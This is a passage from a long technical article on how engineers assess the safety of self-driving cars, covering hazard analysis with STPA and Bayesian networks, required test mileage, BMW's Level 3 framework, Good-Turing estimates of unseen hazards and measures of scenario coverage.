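The method finds the worst case only for the data that the assessor enters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when those data lack detail. Its example is a safety monitor, a program that checks each manoeuvre the car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening for no reason or by allowing something dangerous, and a log may record that it made a mistake without recording which kind.

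As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, the missing detail has no effect, and the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions either way. After a single mistake the results diverge. Take a monitor that has made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one wrong one. An assessor who does not know the kind of mistake needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who does know needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. Under weaker prior beliefs, no number of correct decisions is enough. (These figures count single decisions by one program, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert them into miles.)

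A more detailed record can lead to less confidence. An assessor who knows that the monitor allowed something dangerous can consider the possibility that a good monitor almost never makes that kind of mistake, and that nearly all its rare errors are needless interventions. If so, a monitor that has made such a mistake is probably not a good one. An assessor who doesn't know which kind of mistake occurred cannot reason this way, and the "conservative" result is far too optimistic.

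If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out which, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention, usually by simulation, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

Salako and Muhammad also relax the assumption that each decision is independent of the one before. In their example, an assessor with some doubt about independence gains confidence at first as the clean record grows, but eventually loses all of it. A very long clean record could mean that the monitor has been working in easy conditions. Confidence disappears completely because the assessor always assumes the worst case, which few people would do in practice. But the concern is sensible, since a hundred million miles on the same dry, familiar streets are weaker evidence of safety than the rule of three suggests.

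### Ways to drive less

Developers can't feasibly drive the full distance, so they look for ways to shorten it. Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Continental, a car-parts maker that funded the work, reviewed ten such methods. They rated how much each method might undermine the validity of the result and how much work remains before developers can use it, though they call these ratings subjective.

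| Method | How it saves driving | Threats to validity | Work still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Count dangerous behaviour instead of the rarer harm | Few to some | None |
| Splitting the dangerous behaviour | Measure separately how often the trigger occurs and how often the car then fails | Few to some | None to some |
| Redundancy | Test each independent channel to a lower standard | Some | None |
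| Lower certainty | Accept less than, say, 95% confidence | Serious | None |
| Sequential testing | Review the results during the test, under rules fixed beforehand | Some | None |
| Bayesian statistics | Include earlier evidence | Few to serious | None to major |
| High-yield routes | Drive where dangerous situations are common | Serious | Major |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolate from near misses to crashes | Few to serious | Some |
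| Virtual field testing | Replace road miles with simulated ones | Some | Major |
| Scenario-based testing | Test selected situations | Some | Some |

The first method can greatly reduce the number of miles needed. Suppose a car sometimes brakes for no reason, and society will accept one injury from this per 100 million miles. The rule of three then requires 300 million miles without an injury. But most needless braking hurts nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another car is following too closely in one case out of ten, that its driver fails to react in time in one of ten such cases, and that one in ten of the resulting collisions injures someone. Needless braking then causes one injury per 1,000 cases, so it is enough to show that it happens less than once per 100,000 miles. That takes 300,000 miles without any needless braking.

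This method works only if the three fractions are right for the car being tested. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a car that drives itself all the time influences which situations it gets into, so fractions measured on other cars may not apply. The method also handles only one kind of dangerous behaviour at a time, and the developer has to name that behaviour before calculating anything. It can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed for a known problem such as phantom braking, but it doesn't reduce the driving needed for failures nobody has thought of.

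Butler and Finelli's objection applies to redundancy. If a camera and a lidar fail independently, the developer can test each to a modest standard, but thick fog may make both fail at once. Simulated miles cost little, and simulation can also help the developer estimate rare failures faster. But the developer has to show that the simulated results hold on the road.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that every method has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace field testing. But they also accept that field testing alone is infeasible at higher levels of automation. The draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that about as much road testing seems appropriate for Level 3 cars, which watch the road themselves but can still ask a person to take over, as for current Level 2 driver assistance. Betschinske and colleagues write that developers could not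 drive the required distance for such cars if they derived it in the same way as for driver assistance.

### A limit on the total only

Even a developer that could drive the full distance would learn only about the total rate of harm. Two cars could each cause one death per 200 million miles, one because of a single flaw and the other because of a thousand flaws that each cause one death per 200 billion miles. Both would have the same chance of passing any test based on the number of deaths, so the developer could not tell from the result which kind of car it has. Repairing the single flaw would remove the entire risk, but repairing one of the thousand would make almost no difference, so the developer of the second car would need a remedy that works against many flaws at once, such as a lower speed.

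The mileage total is also evidence only about the conditions in which the cars drove. If the test fleet never encountered a flooded underpass, its clean record doesn't show how the cars would handle one, however many miles they drove elsewhere.

A limit on deaths is especially weak evidence about a hazard that has not killed anyone yet. Suppose that low sun behind a traffic light makes a car run a red light once every ten million miles, and that one such error in fifty kills somebody. Over 275 million miles, the car would run about 27 red lights, with a 58% chance that nobody would die as a result. If nothing else killed anyone either, the car would pass Kalra and Paddock's test with the flaw still in its software. Engineers could find the flaw without waiting for a death if they investigated every red light the car ran.

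## Listing hazards by analysis before any test

Engineers start before the car drives, working out from its design and operating domain how it could hurt somebody. They do this to identify individual flaws, which a mileage total cannot reveal.

Two older methods come from industries where the main worry is a broken part. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the events that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each part or step could fail and what would follow. But a car that drives past a traffic officer's raised hand may have no broken part. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the assumption that accidents result from unsafe control.

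### A worker directing traffic by hand

Thomas (2019) divides STPA into four steps. In an invented example, engineers apply them to an intersection where a road worker directs traffic by hand.

First, the engineers name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the car enters the intersection while the worker is letting cross-traffic through.

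Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The worker signals to the car, the driving software commands the brakes and motor, and the cameras and lidar supply information about the worker and the other traffic.

Third, they look for unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines these as control actions that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case surroundings. Engineers ask the same four questions about every command. For the command to hold the car at the stop line, the answers might be these:

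| Guide question | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| What if the command is missing? | The car drives on although the worker has signalled it to stop |
| What if the command itself causes harm? | The car brakes so hard that the car behind hits it |
| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The car brakes too late and stops inside the intersection |
| What if it lasts too long or ends too soon? | The car moves off before the worker has waved it on |

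The last question, about duration, is easy to overlook. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) applies the same questions to an automated car's braking command. It lists abrupt, missing and late braking, but marks duration as not applicable to its scenario. Duration matters a great deal for a worker's order to wait, because the order holds until the worker gives another.

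Fourth, the engineers work out how each unsafe action could happen. The car might move off too soon because of an insufficiency in its software, which treats a worker's order as valid only while the cameras can see the worker. The triggering condition is anything that hides the worker, such as a passing truck or low sun. A green traffic light above the intersection could make the error more likely, because the software treats green as a signal to go.

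To prevent this, the software could keep obeying the order until the worker waves the car on, or until the cameras have had a clear view for long enough to establish that the worker has left. But the car might then wait for a worker who has gone home and block a fire engine. Because this is a new hazard, the engineers have to ask the four questions again about the new design.

The analysis also leads to a closed-track test in which a person signals the car to stop, a truck hides that person for one, three or ten seconds, and a dummy car approaches from the side. The car passes if it stays behind the line until it receives the signal to go. The test has 18 versions, which combine the three hiding times with a green, red or switched-off traffic light, by day and by night. *UniSTPA* (2025) describes an extension of STPA, by Khastgir and colleagues, that systematically generates test scenarios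 for automated driving.

### Adding probabilities

STPA lists hazards but not their probabilities. A Bayesian network can add them. It consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes.

*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) used such a network to study why a lidar system misses vehicles. Experts supplied the structure, naming possible causes such as objects that block the view, reflections, weather, and vehicles only partly inside the sensor's field of view. The probabilities came from labelled recordings, which showed, for example, how often the system missed a largely hidden vehicle compared with a fully visible one.

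Adee then used the data to look for causes that the experts had left out. Statistical tests picked out scenes for closer study, and the possible explanations included cars loaded on a trailer and mistakes in the labels. Adee eventually added traffic density to the network as a new triggering condition. The recordings could reveal this common condition because they contained plenty of traffic. They would help much less with a cause that appears once in a million miles, and Adee lists rare events among the method's limitations.

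### The framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW combined expert judgement, experiments and field data for its Personal Pilot L3. This system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The paper's examples use illustrative numbers rather than BMW's real figures.

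The acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance, meaning the machine driver must cause less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours of comparable driving. The machine driver must stay below this rate by some margin.

Engineers first list the hazards by pairing each traffic situation with something dangerous that the car could do in it. They ignore the causes for now, because a collision is equally bad whether a software bug or a weak sensor led to it. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, had proposed a similar shortcut, so that experts would not have to examine separate scenarios for every possible malfunction. The risk from each pair is then a product:

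injuries per hour = *f* × *b* × *c* × *i*

Here *f* is how often the situation arises per hour, *b* is the probability that the car behaves dangerously in it, *c* is the probability that a collision follows, and *i* is the probability that the collision injures somebody.

The developer can respond to the result in three ways. One is to accept the risk. For example, trees falling just in front of the car would cause only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour even if the car never reacted, which is 0.4% of the human rate. The developer can also change the product, such as by leaving out automatic lane changes if the sensors cannot support them safely. Otherwise, the developer has to make the dangerous behaviour rare enough.

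The main example of this last case is a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane and becomes visible when the car ahead steers around it. This happens about once every 50 hours. If the automated car does not react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. To keep deaths from this situation below one per billion hours, the car can fail to react in at most one encounter in two million.

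Nobody can stage two million encounters on a test track. The design therefore has three detection channels, using radar, camera and lidar, and the car makes an emergency stop when at least two of them signal for one. Werling and colleagues estimate the probability of failure after *k* failures in *n* trials as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which stays above zero even when there are no failures. If the channels miss the obstacle zero, one and two times in 1,000 staged encounters, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels also fail independently, at least two of them fail together in about one encounter in 90,000. Testing the whole system as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters to support the same estimate. The estimate is still about 20 times the target, so this record alone would not be enough.

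The reduction in testing depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 contains a condition that makes two channels fail at once. The system would then fail about ten times as often as calculated, but 1,000 staged encounters would have a 90% chance of never including that condition. As an example of a shared weakness, Werling and colleagues mention that radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background.

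To find such influences, sensor specialists list everything that might affect how far away a channel detects the obstacle. Experiments then establish which factors matter. The example has four: the stopped vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the automated car's speed, and rain. Engineers could change one factor at a time from a baseline, but after 100 runs this design identifies position and speed as important and misses the effect of the angle. A second design, which tests all 16 combinations of high and low values, also detects the angle's effect after 96 runs.

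Werling and colleagues generated the example data from a formula, so we can see the reason. The effect of the angle cancels out exactly at low speed but is large at high speed. The first design changed the angle only at low speed, so no number of repeated runs could have detected the effect. In real experiments, engineers keep the raw sensor recordings so they can reprocess them with each new software version.

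Customers' cars supply data on how often the situation occurs and at what speeds and angles. These cars have older sensors, so data on how well the new ones perform must come from a development fleet and track experiments. Accident statistics link the collision to injuries. Where the data do not show how the variables depend on one another, experts decide which arrows to draw in the Bayesian network. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. A model that treated these effects as unrelated could underestimate the risk.

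A stochastic simulation then estimates the remaining risk by drawing random cases from the network. In the example, each of 100,000 simulated encounters begins with a random choice of vehicle (a car 72% of the time and a truck 28%), position, angle and speed. The program draws a detection distance for each channel, works out when the second channel demands braking, and calculates the speed of any collision as

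√(*v*² − 2*ad*)

where *v* is the car's speed, *a* is its braking deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and *d* is the distance left when braking starts. A car travelling at 60 km/h that starts braking 15 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 30 km/h. The program converts the collision speed and the vehicles' masses into a probability of injury, and averages this over all the encounters.

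The simulated car causes 56 severe or fatal injuries per million encounters, give or take 11. At one encounter per 50 hours, that is about 1.1 per million hours, so the rate for this one situation is seven times the human rate for all situations combined. Werling and colleagues find that, of all the inputs, the car's own speed contributes most to the risk. They reject a lower speed limit for the whole system because drivers could then seldom use the system. But in the field data, vehicles stop partly in the lane when the next lane is congested, so the car only needs to limit its speed relative to the traffic beside it.

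Engineers repeat this process until the total over all the listed situations meets the acceptance criterion. The simulation leaves out software bugs because there is no broadly accepted way to measure their probability. BMW relied on the development rules in ISO 26262 for these. The margin of error of 11 covers only the randomness of the simulation, so it would be just as small if the network were missing an important cause.

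### Why a motorway jam is an easier case

Traffic in a motorway jam is slow, moves in one direction and includes few kinds of road user. The example product in Werling and colleagues' framework also stays out of rain and construction sites, and each exclusion removes many hazards from the list. A city robotaxi has to change lanes, turn across traffic and obey hand signals. Its operator can't leave these tasks out and still offer a useful service. BMW could also draw on data from cars that customers were already driving in jams, whereas a robotaxi company has much less data about a city it has just entered.

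The Level 3 car can ask its driver to take over when rain begins or a construction site approaches, and it stops in its lane if the driver doesn't respond. This helps with changes the car can detect early, but not with sudden events. In the falling-tree example, Werling and colleagues assume that the driver does nothing.

A driver also affects how seriously engineers rate a hazard. ISO 26262 bases its ratings on how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table. A life-threatening hazard in a very common situation is in class D, the strictest, if it is difficult to control, but only in class B if it is simple to control. For an empty robotaxi, engineers cannot count on someone inside to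 justify the lower class.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm point out that a lower rating does not remove a hazard. They examined the risk that a Level 2 hands-off system might switch on where it should not. Under ISO 26262, they rated this hazard below all the safety classes because the driver remained responsible. Their assessment under ISO 21448 still found that it could cause severe injuries.

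### What the lists leave out

Analysts can find new combinations of conditions they have already named. If their list includes hand signals and blocked views, they can combine the two and anticipate a crash like the one in May 2026, in which passing traffic hid a police officer from a Waymo car. But 30 named conditions make 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and 27,405 groups of four, so analysts have to choose which to examine.

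Werling and colleagues rely on the principle that a few factors and simple interactions usually account for most of a system's behaviour. The principle is a reasonable guide to how far away a sensor normally detects a car, but a weaker one to rare accidents. Burton and McDermid (2023) warn in *Closing the gaps* that some of the remaining triggering conditions will be complex interactions between the system and its environment, which are difficult if not impossible to predict.

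A condition that nobody has named can't appear in any combination, and an experiment with four factors can reveal a fifth only if something unexpected happens during a run and somebody investigates it. Werling and colleagues concede that no method they know of can claim to find every hazard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) bases confidence in completeness on continuous review by appropriate people at the right time. More reviewers with different experience will probably add to the list, but their agreement doesn't measure how much is still missing. Developers need to estimate that statistically from what turns up in driving.

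The analysis may also become harder as software moves to end-to-end systems, in which one trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such a model has fewer separate steps for analysts to examine. *UniSTPA* notes a lack of comprehensive analysis of these systems.

There is little evidence on how complete these lists are. Leveson and Thomas (2018) report in *STPA Handbook* that analysts using STPA found everything that older methods found and more. In some cases, they add, only STPA identified the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. However, they are promoting their own method and give no numbers with the claim. In another comparison, on a military helicopter's warning system, Leveson and a US Air Force officer found the same causes of hazards as an independent traditional analysis, plus others. That comparison did not check either list against later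 failures.

No study seems to have compared analysts' lists of hazards for self-driving cars with the failures that later occurred, but two hospital studies have made similar comparisons. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compares FMEA lists for two antibiotics with 22 reported incidents. The teams had listed the types of failure behind 13 of them, or 59%. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that analysts of lung radiotherapy had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. These samples are small, come from a different field, and include only reported incidents. The share missed among very rare failures could be higher.

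Seven of the nine antibiotic incidents that the teams had not listed were omitted doses. The teams would have found these by using the first guide question of STPA, which is what happens if an action is missing. Their estimates of how often each failure occurred also had little relation to how often staff reported it. Experts may therefore be more useful for naming causes than for estimating their probabilities, which supports Adee's decision to take the probabilities from data.

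## Estimating how many hazards have not yet been seen

Developers can use test driving to estimate how many hazards are missing from their list, because hazards occur on the road at their natural frequency and some occur more than once. If almost every dangerous situation in a test log is one the engineers had seen before, there are probably few hazards left to find, but if almost all of them are new, most hazards are probably still missing from the list.

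Gansch and Adee divide uncertainty into chance, lack of knowledge and plain ignorance. They call estimating the number of unseen hazards "uncertainty forecasting", and want developers to use it at release as part of the argument that little plain ignorance remains.

### Hazards that appear only once

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test fleet drives a million kilometres and behaves dangerously 300 times. Engineers sort these incidents into 60 distinct hazards. Of these hazards, 18 appeared once, 10 appeared twice, and 32 appeared three or more times.

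Of the 300 encounters, 18 were each the only one of their type in the log, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest of the log. If the next million kilometres resemble the last, about 18 encounters should be of types not in the log. Even if the engineers repaired all 60 known hazards perfectly, the car would still behave dangerously about 18 times per million kilometres.

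This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking German codes in the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published. To see why it works, we can consider a hazard that the car meets at an average rate of *r* per kilometre. The chance of not meeting it in *n* kilometres is exp(−*rn*), as in the rule of three, and the chance of meeting it exactly once is *rn* × exp(−*rn*).

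A hazard that has not appeared yet will cause *r* encounters per kilometre in future. On average, then, each hazard adds *r* × exp(−*rn*) to the rate of encounters with unseen types, which is its chance of appearing exactly once, divided by *n*. This holds for every hazard, whatever its *r*, so it also holds for their sum:

rate of encounters with unseen types ≈ number of types seen exactly once / distance driven

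A sample's missing mass is the total probability of the types that do not appear in it. In the example, it is 18 out of 300, so before any repair, about 6% of the car's dangerous encounters would involve a hazard not in the log.

The estimate of 18 per million kilometres depends partly on chance. If the encounters are random, its typical error is √(18 + 20), or about 6, where 18 is the number of types seen once and 20 is twice the number seen twice. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 6 to 30 per million kilometres, which is two typical errors either side of the estimate.

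The estimated rate also does not determine how many hazards contribute to it. Suppose all the rare hazards are equally frequent, each appearing *x* times per million kilometres on average. For every hazard that never appeared, there would then be *x* that appeared once and *x*²/2 that appeared twice. With 18 seen once and 10 seen twice, *x* is about 1.1, and about 16 hazards never appeared. Real hazards differ in frequency, which can only raise this number, so 16 is an estimate of the minimum. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

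No similar calculation gives a maximum, because the 18 encounters per million kilometres could come from a few dozen hazards or mostly from millions of far rarer ones.

To decide whether 18 encounters per million kilometres is acceptable, a developer has to estimate how much harm those encounters would cause. If one encounter in a thousand injures somebody, that rate means about one injury every 56 million kilometres. But engineers can measure the fraction of encounters that cause injury only for hazards they have seen, and the unseen ones may be more dangerous.

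### Where the count goes wrong

Like a mileage total, the estimate assumes that the software, the city and the weather stay the same.

The estimate also assumes that encounters with hazards are independent of each other. Suppose a storm floods an underpass and ten test cars drive into the water. The log then contains ten encounters with flooding, so flooding doesn't count as a hazard seen once, even though the fleet met only one storm. Clusters like this make the estimate too low. Engineers can reduce the problem by counting all the encounters from one storm as one.

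The estimate also requires engineers to recognise every encounter with a hazard, so it covers only the kinds of hazard that somebody would notice on meeting them. If a car drives past a police officer's raised hand when no traffic is coming, nothing happens, and the log may show an ordinary pass through an intersection. This limit is serious because developers are more likely to search their logs for problems they already know about.

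Finally, engineers have to agree on what counts as one type of hazard, because the estimate depends on it. Koopman asks in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, among reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. An engineer could file a failure in that scene under children, rain, reflections or unusual clothing, or create a new type for the combination. If engineers gave each of the 300 encounters its own type, all 300 would count as seen once, and the estimate would rise from 18 to 300 per million kilometres. If they put all 300 in a single type, the estimate would fall to zero.

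### Collecting every type of scenario

Developers often sort whole traffic scenarios, most of them harmless, into types and ask whether their catalogue is complete. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers a child must buy at random to fill an album. Here the stickers are randomly recorded scenarios, and the album is full once the developer has seen every type, such as a lane change or another car cutting in.

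Unlike a sticker collector, who can see from the album how many stickers there are, a developer doesn't know how many scenario types exist. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one imaginary undiscovered type, whose probability the developer chooses, and scale down the probabilities of the known types so that the total is still 1. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared at least once, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of scenarios that was enough to complete the collection in, say, 95% of the runs. A developer that has recorded more scenarios than this may stop collecting.

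Hauer and colleagues tried the rule on four catalogues. They took the probabilities for one, a catalogue of six city types, from an earlier study of recorded driving, and invented the probabilities for the other three.

| Catalogue | Scenarios needed if the undiscovered type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 motorway types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45 motorway types | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
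| 6 city types | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30 city types | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of these figures are close to three divided by the probability of the undiscovered type, which is the rule of three again. When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the collector will almost certainly have seen the others by the time it appears. (The two motorway figures in the last column are about 11% too high for this explanation, and the paper doesn't comment on the difference.)

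The catalogue of 30 city types behaves differently because half of its types are very rare, with probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000. The collector has to wait for these too, which is sensible because a catalogue with many rare types could easily have missed a few more like them.

With 50,000 recorded scenarios, the developer of the 45-type catalogue could stop looking for types as common as 1 in 10,000, even if it required 99% certainty. For types that occur in only 1 in 100,000 scenarios, it would need more than ten times as many recordings.

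The guarantee covers a single missing type, but many rarer types could together make up a noticeable share of traffic. A developer can put an upper bound on their combined share by freezing the catalogue and then recording new scenarios. If 30,000 new scenarios all fit the catalogue, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the missing types together make up less than 1 in 10,000 scenarios.

A type of scenario that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios is still common by the standards of road safety. If a car passes through ten scenarios per kilometre, it meets such a type every 10,000 kilometres. To rule out a type that occurs once per 100 million kilometres, the developer would need three billion scenarios, or 300 million kilometres of driving. The rule therefore doesn't avoid the enormous distances needed to measure serious harm directly.

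Hauer and colleagues list other limits. Choosing the probability of the undiscovered type in advance is hard, and consecutive scenarios on one drive are not really independent. Recordings from flat country are unlikely to show what happens in the mountains, however many the developer collects. Above all, the rule only helps to decide whether the developer knows all the types. Hauer and colleagues leave open how thoroughly to test the car within each type.

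### Measuring the coverage of a database

In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, propose measures that express coverage as a percentage. They distinguish between whether the collected scenarios cover the operating domain and whether those scenarios cover everything that happened in the recordings.

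Their measure for the operating domain uses tags, which are labels such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". The developer lists the scenario categories and the tags, then counts the scenarios for each combination of category and tag. Coverage is 100% when every combination has at least a chosen number of scenarios.

The other three measures help find gaps in how the developer has described the recordings. One is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. Another is the share of nearby road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. The last is the share of road users' time nearby that they spend playing a main part in a scenario.

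De Gelder and colleagues tested the measures on highD, a public collection of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. It contains more than 40,000 kilometres of driving by over 100,000 vehicles. They treated nearly every vehicle in turn as the automated car and found more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Every combination of category and tag had at least ten scenarios, so tag coverage at that level was 100%.

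About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to a scenario in one of the ten categories. In the other 25%, there was no other vehicle, or none was doing anything the categories describe. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the 75% to 100%.

Raising coverage from 75% to 100% would require no new driving and would reveal no new hazard. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also cover every moment of any recording. Coverage also rises when software detects scenarios that are not there. Full tag coverage of highD provides no evidence about a pedestrian on the motorway, because the tags describe only cars, trucks and their movements. The measures help find gaps in a list, such as a combination with only a dozen examples, but they depend on what somebody chose to include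 in it.

### How finer categories change the answer

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used software to choose the categories. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second scenes from highD to compress each scene into a short list of numbers and assign it to the most similar entry in a catalogue of categories. They made catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 categories from the same scenes and applied Hauer and colleagues' rule to each at 95% certainty.

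| Categories | Scenarios needed if the undiscovered type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

If the developer is looking for undiscovered types that occur in 1 in 1,000 scenes, the 9,841 scenes are more than enough for 64 categories but only a third of what 128 categories require. The traffic is the same in both cases, but finer categories are rarer, so the rarest of them take longer to appear. A category seen once in 9,841 scenes has an estimated probability of about 1 in 10,000, and by the rule of three, the developer needs about 30,000 scenes to be confident of seeing it. An undiscovered type as rare as 1 in 100,000 takes longer to appear than any known category, so the number of categories no longer affects how many scenes are needed.

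Roßberg and colleagues call their figures approximations because they could run only a fraction of the simulations the method requires. They also have no reliable way to choose the number of categories. A developer with few recordings has a reason to prefer coarse categories, which make the collection look complete sooner, but a coarse category may combine a harmless scene with a dangerous one.

Engineers could count two encounters as the same type of hazard when one repair fixes both. This rule draws on a concept from software testing, the failure region. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a set of situations in which the car fails and which a single repair removes. Engineers may not know whether two encounters belong to the same type until they have made the repair, but the rule ties the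 count to how often the repaired car will still fail, which is what they want to predict.

### Many hazards, each very rare

Suppose two cars each behave dangerously once per million kilometres. One has ten hazards, each occurring once per 10 million kilometres. The other has a thousand, each occurring once per billion kilometres. Both cars drive 10 million kilometres, and engineers then fully repair every hazard that appeared and add no new ones.

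| | Car with 10 hazards | Car with 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters expected during the test | 10 | 10 |
| Different hazards found | 6.3 | 9.95 |
| Hazards seen exactly once | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Encounters per million km after repair | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Driving needed to remove 90% of the risk | 23 million km | 2.3 billion km |

On average, engineers find more hazards in the car with a thousand hazards than in the car with ten, but repairing them removes only 1% of the first car's risk. Each of that car's hazards has a 99% chance, or exp(−0.01), of never appearing in the test, compared with 37%, or exp(−1), for each hazard in the car with ten.

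The two cars have the same expected total, but engineers keep meeting problems they have seen before in the car with ten hazards, while almost every encounter in the other is new. The Good-Turing estimate uses this difference by dividing the number of hazards seen exactly once by the 10 million kilometres. This gives 0.37 per million kilometres for the car with ten hazards and 0.99 for the other, the same as their rates after repair.

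Koopman (2018) used a larger version of this comparison in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. He imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and drives a billion test miles. If there are 100 possible surprises, each turns up about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000, only about 1% turn up. After roughly a thousand repairs, the car would go 1.01 million miles between surprises, up from one million.

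The car with 100,000 surprises is an extreme case of the heavy tail that Koopman and Widen warn about. A real car would have both common and rare hazards, so engineers would make quick progress at first and then find that further repairs barely reduced the risk. Koopman calls this limit a ceiling, and argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that it could prevent engineers from reaching acceptable safety by test-driving a car and fixing each failure. A car would need to detect when it was in a situation that nobody had foreseen, and cope with it.

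*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) applies the argument to the ISO 21448 process of finding and repairing hazardous scenarios. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving. An event that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those recordings. If there are many such events, together they will occur much more often, and could invalidate a safety claim based on everything the developer knows. They write that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown scenarios might cost more than any developer could afford.

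### Whether driving hazards have a heavy tail

The argument depends on the shape of the distribution, for which the evidence is indirect. Koopman was careful about this in his 2018 talk, where he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the title of a slide about the real world.

Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each would make a system fail about once in 5,000 years of operation. In a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis running day and night, one such bug would cause a failure about every 15 months, so faults this rare would matter for a large fleet.

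But Adams's percentage is a share of faults, while a heavy tail depends on how much of the risk comes from rare faults. Suppose a system has 1,000 faults, of which 600 are 5,000-year bugs. Together, those 600 would cause a failure about once every eight years. Ten faults that each cause a failure every five years would together cause two failures a year. So most of the faults can be extremely rare while almost all the risk comes from a few common ones.

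Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that one simple power law describes the random variation in both human and automated driving, including its extremes. They argue that existing models often produce unrealistic collision rates largely because those models represent the extremes badly. Extreme values are much more common under a power law than under a bell curve, so the finding is a reason to expect more violent braking or swerving. It doesn't show that there are very many different hazards, since extreme braking could be a single hazard that varies in strength.

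However, Tech Brew (2026) reports that many of the situations behind recent robotaxi incidents are too common to count as edge cases, and gives the example of Waymo cars having trouble around school buses. If common situations still cause much of the harm, developers can gain a lot from ordinary testing and repair before they reach Koopman's ceiling.

A developer could check whether its car's hazards have a heavy tail by repeating the Good-Turing estimate as the car covers more distance. For the car with ten hazards, the expected rate of encounters with unseen types falls from 0.37 per million kilometres after 10 million kilometres to 0.14 after 20 million and 0.02 after 40 million. For the car with a thousand hazards, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.98 and 0.96 over the same distances. The developer would have to keep the software and the operating domain nearly constant during the test, or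 adjust for the changes.

### When to stop testing

Many developers now rely on scenario-based testing, in which they choose difficult situations and run the car through them in simulation or on a track. Zhao and colleagues argue that this practice lacks a statistical foundation. The problems they leave open include when a developer may stop testing and how much risk remains at that point.

Full coverage doesn't settle how much risk remains. The probability that a car fails in a randomly chosen scenario is a sum over all scenario types:

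probability of failure = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ

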